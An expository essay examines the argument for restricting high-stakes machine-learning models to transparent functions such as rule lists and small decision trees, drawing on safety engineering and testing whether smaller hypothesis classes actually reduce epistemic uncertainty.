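# Inherently safe design in machine learning: restricting models to simple, understandable functions

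## The argument for transparent models as safe design

Inherently safe design is the engineering principle of removing a hazard from a system instead of controlling it. Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the term for a proposal that developers let a learning algorithm choose only among functions a person can read and follow, such as a list of three if-then rules. The proposal excludes larger, more flexible functions, such as deep neural networks, because nobody can follow them from input to output. Varshney, then at IBM, set out the proposal in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), and Varshney and Alemzadeh developed it further in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016). Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, reached a similar recommendation by a different argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).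 All three researchers are concerned with decisions that can seriously harm people, such as those about bail, loans and medical treatment.

### What a learning algorithm chooses from

Supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, starts from examples labeled with the right answer. Varshney illustrates this with credit scoring in the computing magazine XRDS (2019). Each example is a past loan applicant. The features are the applicant's income, education and occupation, and the label records whether the applicant had defaulted three years later. The algorithm looks for a function h that maps the features x to the correct label y, and the lender then applies h to new applicants.

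Every learning algorithm chooses its model from a restricted set of functions, called its hypothesis class and written H. Decision trees form one such class and neural networks another.

To compare the functions in H, the developer needs a measure of error. A loss function L assigns a number to each pair of prediction and true label, for instance 0 when they agree and 1 when they differ, or the squared difference when the label is a quantity. The risk of h is its expected loss over all the cases that may come up:

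$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}[L(h(X),Y)]$$

Here X and Y are the features and the label of a case drawn at random, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such cases, each weighted by its probability. In practice nobody knows those probabilities. The developer has only a training set of m examples, and so replaces the expectation with an average over them, the empirical risk:

$$\hat{R}(h)=\frac{L(h(x_1),y_1)+L(h(x_2),y_2)+\dots+L(h(x_m),y_m)}{m}$$

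Empirical risk minimization means choosing the h in H that makes this average smallest. With a loss of 0 or 1, the empirical risk is the share of training examples that h gets wrong, so 80 mistakes on 1,000 past loans give 0.08.

The method assumes that the training examples and all future cases come independently from the same distribution. If they do, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as m grows. With few examples and a complex class, the empirical risk may still be far from the true risk, because a complex class nearly always contains some function that happens to fit the accidents of the sample. Statisticians address this with structural risk minimization, which limits the complexity of H or adds a penalty for complexity. Restricting the class is therefore ordinary practice, and it trades approximation error (the best function may no longer be in the class) against estimation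 error (limited data may lead to a poor choice within it). The proposal for transparent models adds a different kind of restriction by requiring that people be able to read whatever function the algorithm returns.

### Four transparent forms

Rudin argues that no single definition of an interpretable model works for every field. She writes that such a model usually has some constraint on its form. For tabular data, the constraint is often sparsity, meaning that the model has few terms, because people can handle only about seven items at once.

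A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. Rudin reproduces one, produced by the RiskSLIM algorithm, that predicts whether police will arrest a person within three years of release. Of its five items, one adds a point for being 18 to 24 at release, one subtracts a point for being 40 or older, and the rest add points for prior arrests. A 45-year-old with no prior arrests scores −1, for a predicted risk of 11.9%. A 22-year-old with none scores 1, for a risk of 50.0%, and the highest possible score, 4, means a risk of 95.3%.

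A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first one that applies settles the prediction. Rudin's example comes from an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) and data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts arrest within two years:

- if the person is male and 18 to 20 years old, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest;
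- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

That is the complete model. A judge could apply it without a computer.

A decision tree has a question at each fork, and the answer determines which branch to follow. For example, the first question in a lender's tree might be whether the applicant missed a payment last year. If not, the tree predicts repayment. If so, the next question is whether the applicant's debts exceed half of a year's income. The tree predicts default if they do and repayment otherwise. This tree is shallow, with two questions and three end points, or leaves.

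A generalized additive model, or GAM, gives each feature its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves. For a yes-or-no label with probability p, the usual version is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_k(x_k)$$

In another invented example, a lender's GAM starts from −1.0, an applicant's income adds 0.6, and their years in the same job subtract 0.3. The sum is −0.7, or a default probability of about 33%. The curve for each feature can take whatever shape fits the data, but anyone can plot it on its own and see, for example, how much a given income raises or lowers the prediction.

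The form alone does not make a model readable. Older tree-building methods add conditions one by one, and Rudin points out that they may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. The restriction therefore has to cover size as well. CORELS handles this by making size part of what it minimizes:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f\text{ misclassifies example }i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)\right)$$

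Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of rule lists, n is the number of training examples, the size is the number of rules, and λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. Problems of this type are computationally hard in general, but CORELS found the optimal list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

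### What engineers mean by safety

Möller argued in *Analysing Safety* (2005) that defining a safe system as one with low risk leaves out the crucial matter of gaps in what people know. Every figure for risk is an estimate that may be wrong.

Hansson, in *Safe Design* (2006), explains this using decision theory's distinction between risk and uncertainty. A gambler at a roulette table knows the odds and so decides under risk. Choosing between two dinner parties is a decision under uncertainty, because the person doesn't know the odds and perhaps cannot even list the possible outcomes. Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge that someone could obtain in principle, even if gathering it would be impractical.

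Hansson then imagines a ship-builder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. Analysts estimate that the ship is so unlikely to sink that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved, and they recommend leaving them out. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be a disaster. He concedes that reducing uncertainty is, strictly speaking, an aim about knowledge and not a practical one. Still, a design with less uncertainty about its dangers keeps the risk within stricter bounds than one with more.

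Following this line of work by Möller and his colleagues, Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety as the reduction or minimization of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty associated with unwanted outcomes severe enough to count as harmful. They do not treat a spam filter that loses an email as a safety issue, because the result is only an annoyance. When the outcomes are harmful, an engineer has to reduce both the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected ones.

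In *Principles of engineering safety* (2008), Möller and Hansson collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four strategies. Varshney and Alemzadeh looked for a machine learning counterpart to each strategy.

| Strategy | Engineering example | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can read; features that actually cause the outcome |
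| Safety reserves | A bridge that can bear twice the maximal load it will meet | Training against the worst of several possible data distributions |
| Safe fail | An electrical fuse; a dead man's switch on a train | A model that makes no prediction when unsure and passes the case to a person |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, posted warnings | Software that steers its users away from mistakes; open data |

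Airships show how inherently safe design differs from other approaches to safety. A designer who fills an airship with hydrogen, which is flammable, can add apparatus to prevent the gas from igniting, but this controls the hazard only for as long as the apparatus works. Inherently safe design removes the hazard by leaving hydrogen out of the ship.

Developers use the other strategies to prepare for things that may go wrong. For safety reserves, let θ stand for whatever the developer does not know, such as the distribution of cases the model will be used on, and let $R^*(\theta)$ be the risk of the best model for a given θ. A robust method picks the h that minimizes the largest possible shortfall, $\max_\theta\,(R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta))$. A safe-fail system commonly measures the distance between a case and the decision boundary, the line at which the prediction flips, and refers cases close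 to the boundary to a person. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that this distance means little in regions with no training data, because the boundary there reflects the choice of H and not any evidence. They recommend that people always examine cases with a rare combination of features.

### The origin of the idea in chemical plants

Engineers have always tried to eliminate hazards, but Trevor Kletz of the chemical company ICI made this a general approach to chemical plant safety. He gave a lecture titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak" in 1977 and published it in 1978. Dennis Hendershot, a process-safety specialist, tells the history in CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers.

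The background to inherently safe design is the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz explains that the plant oxidized cyclohexane, and because only a small part of it reacted on each pass, large amounts of hot, flammable liquid circulated under pressure. Some of it leaked, turned to vapour and exploded. Kletz proposed using less of the liquid, choosing a safer one, keeping it under milder conditions, or eliminating the hazardous operation, rather than adding protective equipment, the usual remedy. Later handbooks also list simplification as a strategy, because needless complexity creates openings for error.

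Kletz does not count fire insulation as inherently safe, even though it works without anyone switching it on, because it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can take it down and forget to replace it. He does count a material that cannot burn. In another of his examples, a storage tank for a nonflammable liquid is made of translucent plastic, so the operator can see the level directly and does not depend on an instrument that may be out of order. A rule list is rather like that tank, since users can read the model directly and do not depend on a separate explanation that may be wrong, as they would with an opaque model.

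Kletz asked designers to make a low stock of hazardous material one of their aims, but he did not want to ban plants with large stocks. Hendershot adds that a process can be inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and that removing one hazard may introduce another. The property that makes gasoline dangerous also makes it useful. Anyone who applies the principle to machine learning has to name the hazard that the design removes.

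### Varshney's version for machine learning

For Varshney, the hazard is that a model may depend on quirks of its training data without anyone knowing. Such a dependence is a spurious component, a part of the decision function relying on a pattern that holds in the training data but not in the conditions of use.

Empirical risk minimization offers little protection here. According to Varshney, it addresses the risk half of safety but has several limitations. The training data may come from a different distribution than the cases the model will be used on, and the developer may be unable to find out what that distribution was. Even with the right distribution, the training set may have no examples in large regions, where the behaviour of h depends only on the choice of H. The theory also concerns averages over very many cases, whereas a hospital may apply a model to a handful of patients.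 The loss function measures the distance between predictions and labels, not loss of life or quality of life.

These gaps matter more in some applications than in others. Varshney classes medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing as Type A applications, where errors harm people, representative data are hard to get and the model makes relatively few predictions. In Type B applications, such as choosing the compression level of a video stream or the top story on a news site, errors do little harm and the developer can test on millions or billions of clicks. Varshney thinks risk minimization is enough for Type B and asks for safety strategies only in Type A.

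Varshney argues that deep neural networks and gradient boosting (a method that combines many small trees into one large model) can reach high accuracy by exploiting quirks in the data, but are so complex that it is very difficult to understand how they will react once those quirks are gone. To make a model inherently safe, a developer can insist that people be able to interpret it and can exclude features that have no causal relation to the outcome. When people examine an interpretable model, they can notice a function that captures a quirk and exclude it. Both approaches require constraints on the hypothesis space H beyond those of structural risk minimization. Varshney accepts that accuracy may fall as a result, at least on test data from the same distribution as the training data, in exchange for lower epistemic uncertainty.

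Varshney and Alemzadeh describe an IBM project to predict which employees would resign within the next six months. The team insisted on interpretability and used C5.0, a program that grows decision trees and can turn them into a set of rules. A few of the predictive features concerned people who had joined IBM when it acquired their employer and whose contracts obliged them to stay for a fixed period. The pattern was real in the historical records but would not continue. Varshney and Alemzadeh credit the discovery to the insistence on interpretability. Their account comes from people involved in the project and includes no comparison with a team that had an opaque model and the usual diagnostic tools. The project also used safe fail. The data might contain only one employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion, for example, and the team inspected such unusual cases manually.

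In their joint paper, Varshney and Alemzadeh also make a claim that is not in Varshney's first paper, that explaining an opaque model after training it is not inherently safe design. Many developers produce such a post hoc explanation, which is a separate account of the model's outputs, and may then use it to repair the model. Varshney and Alemzadeh allow that this can be appealing for other reasons, but they object that the model does not make its predictions by the rule that the explanation describes. Varshney adds in *XRDS* that, because the opaque model still makes the predictions, an explanation will sometimes be inconsistent with them. He says this happens most often exactly where the model lacks robustness.

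### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin writes about the practice of explaining black boxes and does not start from a definition of safety. She defines a black box as a function that is too complicated for any human to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

Her central argument is that an explanation completely faithful to the original model would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that differs from the model must therefore be wrong about it somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, Rudin argues, the user cannot tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong, and so has no basis for trusting either the explanation or the model.

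An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions while relying on different features, so matching predictions do not show that it describes how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in that model even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race at all, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. She does not claim to know how COMPAS works, but argues that the linear approximation could not settle the question and that a published model would have.

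Rudin also has practical objections to opaque models. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. With a transparent model, they could see what was missing. COMPAS also requires more than 130 inputs. Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one error (about 73% if errors are independent). And when an opaque model goes wrong, its owner has to troubleshoot both the model and the explanation.

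Rudin goes further than Varshney and Alemzadeh on accuracy. She calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy, and says that for structured data with meaningful features there is often no significant difference between complex and simple models. In her work on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data brought significant improvements. The most accurate predictors were sparse models. Varshney takes a similar view in *XRDS*, where he says that interpretable functions tend to be at least as accurate as black boxes when the features describe the task well.

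Rudin admits that transparent models take more work. The optimization is harder, the analysts need to know the field, and many organizations have nobody with the training. For high-stakes decisions, she considers a flawed model worse than the extra work. She also suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She says some fields may require a black box, but she had not come across one.

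### The four premises

Put together, these works support the conclusion that, where errors can cause serious harm, a developer should restrict the hypothesis class to transparent functions. The argument for it has four premises:

1. A small class of transparent functions leaves less unknown about how the learned model will behave.
2. The form of these functions keeps spurious components out.
3. People can find and remove the spurious components that remain.
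4. The accuracy lost is worth the safety gained.

Premise 1 ties the proposal to the definition of safety. The relevant knowledge is how the model will behave on cases unlike those in its training data, which Varshney says is very hard to foresee with a neural network.

Premise 2 is the closest parallel to the airship because it requires that the class contain no harmful functions. Neither of Varshney's papers states it separately. They mostly describe premise 3, in which people notice quirks and exclude them. This is demanding, since people must examine the model, recognize that some part of it will fail in use, and remove that part without damaging the rest. Engineers classify an audit by people as a procedural safeguard. The proposal therefore counts as inherently safe design only to the extent that the protection comes from the form of the functions rather than from the people who read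 them.

Premise 4 has a weaker and a stronger version. Varshney and Alemzadeh allow for a real loss of accuracy and argue that the reduction in uncertainty justifies it. If Rudin is right about structured data, the loss is often small or zero. Both versions apply only above the threshold of harm. On Varshney's account, a news site choosing its top story has no reason to give up any accuracy for a model that people can read.

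## Whether a smaller class reduces epistemic uncertainty

According to premise 1, a small class of transparent functions reduces uncertainty about how the learned model will behave. But after training, a developer may not know three separate things: which function in the class is best, whether the class contains a good function, and what the function the algorithm returned does. A smaller class usually makes its best function easier to find, but also makes that function more likely to be poor. Knowing what the returned function does depends on being able to read it, and functions in a small class can still be unreadable.

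### The ideal function, the best in the class and the learned one

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, trace the uncertainty of a prediction to the gaps between three functions. The first is an ideal. Someone who knew the true probabilities could choose, for every possible case x, the prediction with the lowest expected loss. The function that does this is the pointwise Bayes predictor, written f*:

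$$f^*(x)=\arg\min_{\hat{y}}\;\mathbb{E}[L(\hat{y},Y)\mid X=x]$$

With a loss of 0 or 1, f* predicts the more probable label. If 80% of the applicants with a certain income, education and occupation repay their loans, f* predicts repayment for all of them and is wrong for the other 20%. This remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance and more examples would not remove it.

The hypothesis class H may not contain f*. The best function that it does contain, h*, is the one with the lowest risk:

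$$h^*=\arg\min_{h\in H}R(h)$$

The developer does not know h* either, because finding it would require the true probabilities. From the training data, the algorithm produces an estimate of it, ĥ, for example by minimizing the empirical risk. The amount by which the learned function falls short of the ideal then splits into two parts:

$$R(\hat{h})-R(f^*)=\underbrace{R(\hat{h})-R(h^*)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{R(h^*)-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

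Hüllermeier and Waegeman's terms are easy to confuse with the names of the two errors. They use "approximation uncertainty" for uncertainty about the gap between ĥ and h*, which produces estimation error, and "model uncertainty" for uncertainty about the gap between h* and f*, which produces approximation error.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider the gap between the learned model ĥ and the best model in the class, h*, and the gap between h* and the best possible predictor, f*. They count both as epistemic because better knowledge could close either one. More training examples bring ĥ closer to h*, but only a different class can bring h* closer to f*. For very flexible classes such as deep neural networks, they think one can safely assume that h* is close to f*. The gap between ĥ and h* then tends to be large, especially when data are sparse. Switching to short rule lists narrows that gap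 but may widen the one between h* and f*.

Statisticians have many tools for estimating how far ĥ may be from h*. Estimating how far h* may be from f* is harder because it would require weighing whole classes of functions against each other, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman do not consider feasible in practice. Most methods therefore assume that the class is adequate and report only the uncertainty that remains under that assumption.

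The choice of features also affects uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two groups of points that overlap when plotted on one feature and separate completely when a second is added. The second feature removes aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because fitting a function in two dimensions takes more data. Deleting a feature has the opposite effects. The model has less to learn, but some differences between people that the feature would have explained look like chance.

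### What a smaller class settles

Hüllermeier and Waegeman isolate the uncertainty about h* with an idealized method called version space learning, which goes back to work by Tom Mitchell in the 1970s. The method assumes that every case has exactly one correct label, that the training labels contain no mistakes and that f* is in the class. A function that gets even one training example wrong then cannot be the right one. The version space is the set of functions that survive:

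$$V=\{h\in H:\;h(x_i)=y_i\text{ for every training example }i\}$$

To predict the label of a new case, the learner applies every function in V to it. The prediction is certain if they all give the same label and uncertain otherwise.

Removing functions from H can only remove functions from V, so it can never make a new point's label uncertain if the data had already determined it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with a class of rectangles, where points inside the rectangle are positive and points outside are negative. The training data in their example determine the labels of two of three new points when the sides must be parallel to the axes, but none of the three when the rectangles may also tilt. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, state the general rule that a larger class has higher epistemic uncertainty and needs more data to resolve it.

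Premise 1 is plainly true in this sense, and an example with a single feature shows how much follows from it. Suppose the training set has negative examples at x = 1, 2 and 3 and positive examples at x = 6, 7 and 8. Let the small class consist of threshold rules, which predict positive whenever x is at least some number t. A threshold rule fits all six examples if t is above 3 and at most 6. The rules that fit disagree about some points between 3 and 6. At x = 4.5, for example, the rule with t = 4 predicts positive and the rule with t = 5 predicts negative. But they all predict positive at x = 10.

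Now let the class also include unions of intervals, which predict positive inside one or more stretches of the line. The stretch from 5 to 9 and the stretch from 5 upward both fit the six examples, but the first makes x = 10 negative and the second makes it positive. This class leaves the label undetermined everywhere except at the six training points, since a function can have a small gap or extra stretch around any new point. With a class this rich, the learner cannot generalize unless it has some further reason to prefer one function to another. Some restriction is therefore necessary for any learning.

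Suppose the true label is positive from 5 to 9 and negative everywhere else. Then f* is not in the class of threshold rules, and all the surviving rules wrongly predict positive at x = 10. More examples below 9 would narrow the range for t, but the rules would still all agree at 10. Unions of intervals that fit the same examples would disagree about the label at 10, which correctly reflects that the examples don't determine it.

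If cases fall evenly between 0 and 10, the best threshold rule has t = 5 and is wrong about every case above 9, an approximation error of 10%. An algorithm that chooses t = 6 is also wrong between 5 and 6, which adds an estimation error of 10%. More data would remove only the estimation error. Even when the training examples come from the same distribution as the future cases, six drawn at random will all miss the stretch above 9 about 53% of the time.

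The restriction to threshold rules thus reduced only the range of functions that might be the best in the class. In doing so, it assumed that the label does not change back beyond the data. None of the six examples is near x = 10, so the certainty there comes entirely from the choice of class.

Such certainty may still be justified if the developer had outside knowledge that supports the restriction. An engineer who knows that a beam that breaks under one load will break under any heavier load has good reason to use a threshold rule, and can then learn a great deal from a few tests. A doctor would have no such reason with body temperature, which is dangerous both when it is very high and when it is very low. The mathematics of the version space is the same in both cases.

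Restricting the class to a single function removes all uncertainty about h*, because there is nothing left to choose, but that function could be arbitrarily bad. Shaker and Hüllermeier note that a learner who commits to one function in this way nominally has zero epistemic uncertainty but only "pretends" to have precise knowledge.

Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same effect in linear classifiers, which divide cases by a straight boundary and become more confident as a case gets farther from it, even where there is hardly any data. They say developers may have to adjust the uncertainty estimates afterwards so that confidence is low in such regions. Varshney and Alemzadeh's warning about distance from the boundary concerned the same problem. Choosing a transparent class does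 not avoid it, since linear models and short rule lists are among the most restrictive classes in use.

### Why uncertainty estimates miss a shared error

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that the standard methods for estimating uncertainty cannot reveal that the class is inadequate and are "fundamentally incomplete". They criticize second-order methods, which produce a distribution of predictions for each case instead of a single prediction. A common example is the deep ensemble, in which a developer trains several neural networks on the same data from different random starting points.

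When the quantity to predict is a number, each network in the ensemble outputs a mean and a variance for every case. If θ stands for the network, the variance of the ensemble's prediction splits into two terms:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{y}\mid x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\text{Var}(\hat{y}\mid x,\theta)]}_{\text{estimate of aleatoric uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\text{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[\hat{y}\mid x,\theta])}_{\text{estimate of epistemic uncertainty}}$$

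The aleatoric estimate is the average of the networks' variances, and the epistemic estimate is the spread of their means. The epistemic estimate therefore reflects errors only when they differ between networks. If all the networks err in the same direction, which statisticians call bias, their means are close together and the epistemic estimate is low.

The error then turns up in the aleatoric estimate. Each network learns its variance from the differences between its predictions and the observed values, and these contain both the noise and the network's own mistake. Writing f(x) for the true mean, $\hat{f}(x)$ for the predicted mean and σ²(x) for the variance of the true noise, Jiménez and colleagues give the expected result as

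$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\sigma}^2(x)]=(f(x)-\hat{f}(x))^2+\sigma^2(x)$$

Suppose the true mean is 1.0, the noise has a variance of 0.01 and every network predicts 0.4. The networks will learn a variance of about 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37, and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty will be close to zero. A better function would remove nearly all of the uncertainty, but a user would conclude from these estimates that the outcome is mostly chance and that there is no point in looking for a better model.

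Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data, for which they knew the true curve and noise. The outcome followed the curve sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) for x between 0 and 1, plus noise with a variance of x⁴. The curve swings rapidly at low x, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth at high x, where the noise is large. An accurate method should therefore give mostly epistemic uncertainty at low x and mostly aleatoric uncertainty at high x.

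The deep ensemble of ten networks made wrong predictions on the left of the curve, yet its epistemic estimate there was low and its noise estimate was far too high. When Jiménez and colleagues increased the training set from 50 examples to 100 and then 500, the epistemic estimate fell, but the predictions on the left stayed wrong and the noise estimate still included the ensemble's own error.

They tested eight methods and found that the bias was often larger than the epistemic estimate. Their results list the bias as a plain deviation and the epistemic estimate as a variance, so one has to square the bias before comparing them. With 100 training examples, the ensemble's deviation from the true curve averaged 0.147, which corresponds to a squared error of at least 0.022, while its epistemic variance averaged 0.007. By this comparison, five of the eight methods gave lower epistemic uncertainty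 than their bias alone would warrant. Two others, both Bayesian, overestimated it, with variances above 2 for a curve that only ranges from −1 to 1.

Jiménez and colleagues also object that an ensemble captures only part of the variation between models. All its members learn from the same training set, so their spread reflects the effect of the random starting point but not the effect of different training data. To measure both, the researchers drew 20 artificial training sets and trained ten networks on each. The ensemble's epistemic estimate was well below the spread of these 200 networks.

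They repeated the test with New York taxi trips, predicting how long each trip would take. They divided about 1.2 million trips into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each. For most of the test trips, the deep ensemble's epistemic estimate was lower than the spread of the 500 networks. The paper gives the share as about 80% in its text but implies 70% in a figure caption. Even the larger spread leaves out any error that all 500 networks share.

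None of these experiments used a transparent model. All the models were neural networks except one Gaussian process, a flexible statistical method. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the bias of such networks mainly to limited data and to regularization, which smooths the learned function, rather than to the class. In a class of short rule lists, the bias would more often come from the class itself. The formula for the learned variance does not distinguish between these sources, so it should understate uncertainty there too, but the experiments don't show by how much. Nor do they favor neural networks, since the misleadingly low estimates came from opaque models. Low reported uncertainty is therefore weak evidence of safety for a class of any size. Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat an epistemic estimate as a lower bound and to check for bias separately, on held-out cases or with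 the help of experts.

In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) proposes a test called epistemic calibration. A method passes if, among all the cases for which it reports the same distribution of predictions, the share that turn out positive equals the mean of that distribution. Hoarau proves that this is equivalent to requiring the reported variance to match the average squared distance between the individual models' predictions and the true share.

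In the threshold example, all the surviving rules predict positive from x = 6 upward, so the reported variance there is zero. If cases are spread evenly up to 10, a quarter of these predictions, those above 9, are wrong. The average squared distance is then (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 instead of zero, so the rules fail the test. Someone with labeled cases from above 9 could therefore discover that the class was inadequate.

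Passing the test would be less informative. If every model gave a probability of 0.75 to all cases from 6 upward, the method would be perfectly calibrated and still badly wrong about x = 10, where the true label is always negative. Hoarau accepts that calibration concerns groups of cases with the same report, not the truth about each case, and so presents the result as complementary to Jiménez and colleagues' argument. The difference is important for a patient or loan applicant who is the unusual member of the group.

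### How many near-equal functions a small class can hold

Even when the class is adequate, the data may not single out one function in it. With real data, usually no function in a small class fits every example, so the version space is empty. Researchers then use the Rashomon set, which contains all functions in the class whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest error in the class. The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who used "Rashomon effect" to mean that many different models may explain the same data about equally well.

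Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) were the first to list every member of the Rashomon set for small decision trees, in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*. They scored each tree by its training error plus a penalty for each leaf, much as CORELS does with rules. A tree belongs to the set if its score is at most (1 + ε) times the best score. For example, if the best tree scores 0.30 and ε is 0.1, the set includes every tree that scores 0.33 or less.

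Checking every possible tree to find these ones is impractical, because ten yes-or-no features and at most four questions in a row already allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees. TreeFARMS, the algorithm of Xin and colleagues, builds trees piece by piece and discards early those that cannot score well enough. Suppose a partly built tree already misclassifies 29% of all examples in its finished leaves and has five leaves at a penalty of 0.01 each. Its score cannot fall below 0.34, however well the unfinished parts turn out, so the algorithm can drop it and every tree that would grow from it. Examples with identical features but different labels raise this minimum further, since any tree must get some of them wrong.

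The table gives results for four datasets with a penalty of 0.01 per leaf. The counts for arrests and credit risk are the running time multiplied by the number of trees per second that Xin and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Examples | Yes-or-no features | Margin ε | Trees in the Rashomon set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk2, a standard test problem | 169 | 11 | 10% | about 100 million |
| COMPAS data: arrest within two years | 6,907 | 12 | 10% | about 265,000 |
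| FICO data: default on a loan | 10,459 | 17 | 10% | about 81,000 |
| Congressional voting records | 435 | 32 | 15% | 1 |

The number of candidates also depends heavily on the settings. On ProPublica's COMPAS data, halving the penalty and widening the margin to 15% raised the count to about a trillion. A small class can also leave just one candidate, as it did on the voting records. That may be partly because the margin is a percentage of the best score. When that score is very low, 15% of it can be less than the penalty for one extra leaf.

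Developers who look for alternatives in the usual way would find hardly any of these trees. Xin and colleagues ran four other methods, including random forests and repeated training on samples of the data, for about as long as TreeFARMS. On Monk2, where TreeFARMS took 46 seconds, one of these methods found 488 distinct trees and others found about 20,000, but most of these trees were not good enough to belong to the Rashomon set. A developer who retrains a model a few hundred times and gets similar trees has therefore not ruled out others.

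Xin and colleagues count trees but do not report how many people would receive conflicting predictions, so the effect on one person's prediction has to be inferred. The counts somewhat overstate the variety of predictions, because a tree that tests age and then prior offences can make exactly the same predictions as one that tests them in the opposite order. But trees with similar accuracy can still make different predictions. When two trees make different yes-or-no predictions for the same person, exactly one of them is wrong. Two trees with errors of 30% and 32% must therefore differ on at least 2% of people, but they could differ on as many as 62%.

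Some evidence suggests that the trees differ in substance. Xin and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest importance of each feature across the trees in the set. In the COMPAS data, the number of prior offences was very important to some near-optimal trees and less important to others. On Monk2, near-optimal trees began with different splits, and the ten best had diverse structures.

Two trees for the COMPAS data might be the same except that one predicts arrest for certain defendants under 21 and the other for those under 23. Their overall errors might be almost identical. A 22-year-old in that group would get a different prediction from each tree, and the court would have no strong reason, based on the data, to prefer either. The defendant's prediction would depend on a tiny difference in the trees' scores, or on which tree the developer happened to like.

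Removing a few training examples can change which tree scores best. Xin and colleagues prove that removing a share s of the examples leaves the new best tree inside the original Rashomon set, provided that the margin ε is at least 2s divided by the original best score. With a best score of 0.25 and 1% of the examples removed, a margin of 8% is enough. In their experiments on survey data about restaurant coupons, trees that did well on the full data mostly continued to do well after such a removal, though the best tree could change. Average accuracy was therefore much more stable than the choice of best tree, and an individual's prediction depends on which tree is best.

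For premise 1, this means that restriction narrows the choice of function but may not settle it. Xin and colleagues see the abundance of candidates as an opportunity, because users who have the full list can choose a tree that is fairer, easier to calculate or more consistent with what experts know about causes. A large set may also contain especially simple models, which is relevant to how much accuracy users must give up for transparency. But the choice is only as good as the reasons for it, and those reasons have to come from outside the training data, on which the candidates perform about equally well.

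### What reading the function adds

Defenders of transparent models can reply that the court uses only one of the 265,000 trees. Anyone who reads that tree knows what it will do, even in cases unlike the training data, which were Varshney's worry with complex models. This is true whatever the other trees would have predicted, and whether or not the class contains a good function.

A simple model has the advantage that people can get an overview of its predictions, beyond computing them one case at a time. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible cases. A decision tree with ten leaves sorts them into ten groups, so someone who has read ten lines knows the prediction for every case, including combinations of features that never occurred in training. A neural network is also a fixed function, and anybody with access to it can calculate its output for a given case. But to get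 an overview, the owner would have to run all 1,048,576 cases and then find some way to summarize the results. If the features can take any numerical value, running every case would be impossible.

The advantage comes from the readability of each function, however, not from the size of the class. There are more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees with up to four questions in a row, but none has more than 16 leaves, and a person could read any of them. A class of two deep neural networks leaves almost no doubt about which function is best, but nobody could follow either network. Premise 1 conflates the small size of a class with the readability of its functions. A small class reduces uncertainty about h*, while readable functions reduce uncertainty about what ĥ does. Short rule lists and small trees have both properties, which makes it easy to credit one property with the benefits of the other.

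Knowing what a function does is also different from knowing whether it is right. In the threshold example, a reader can see from the rule "positive from 5 upward" that it will label x = 10 positive, but not whether x = 10 really is positive. Whether anyone comes to harm depends on both the model's label and the true one. A hospital may know exactly which patients its model will send home without knowing which of them will be in danger there.

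Reading the rule does make the assumption visible. A reader can see that the rule has no upper limit and ask whether very high values might be different, and someone who knows the subject may have the answer. The IBM team found the quirk in its resignation data this way. Users of ten opaque networks that all predict positive at x = 10 see agreement and a low epistemic estimate, neither of which leads them to ask about an upper limit.

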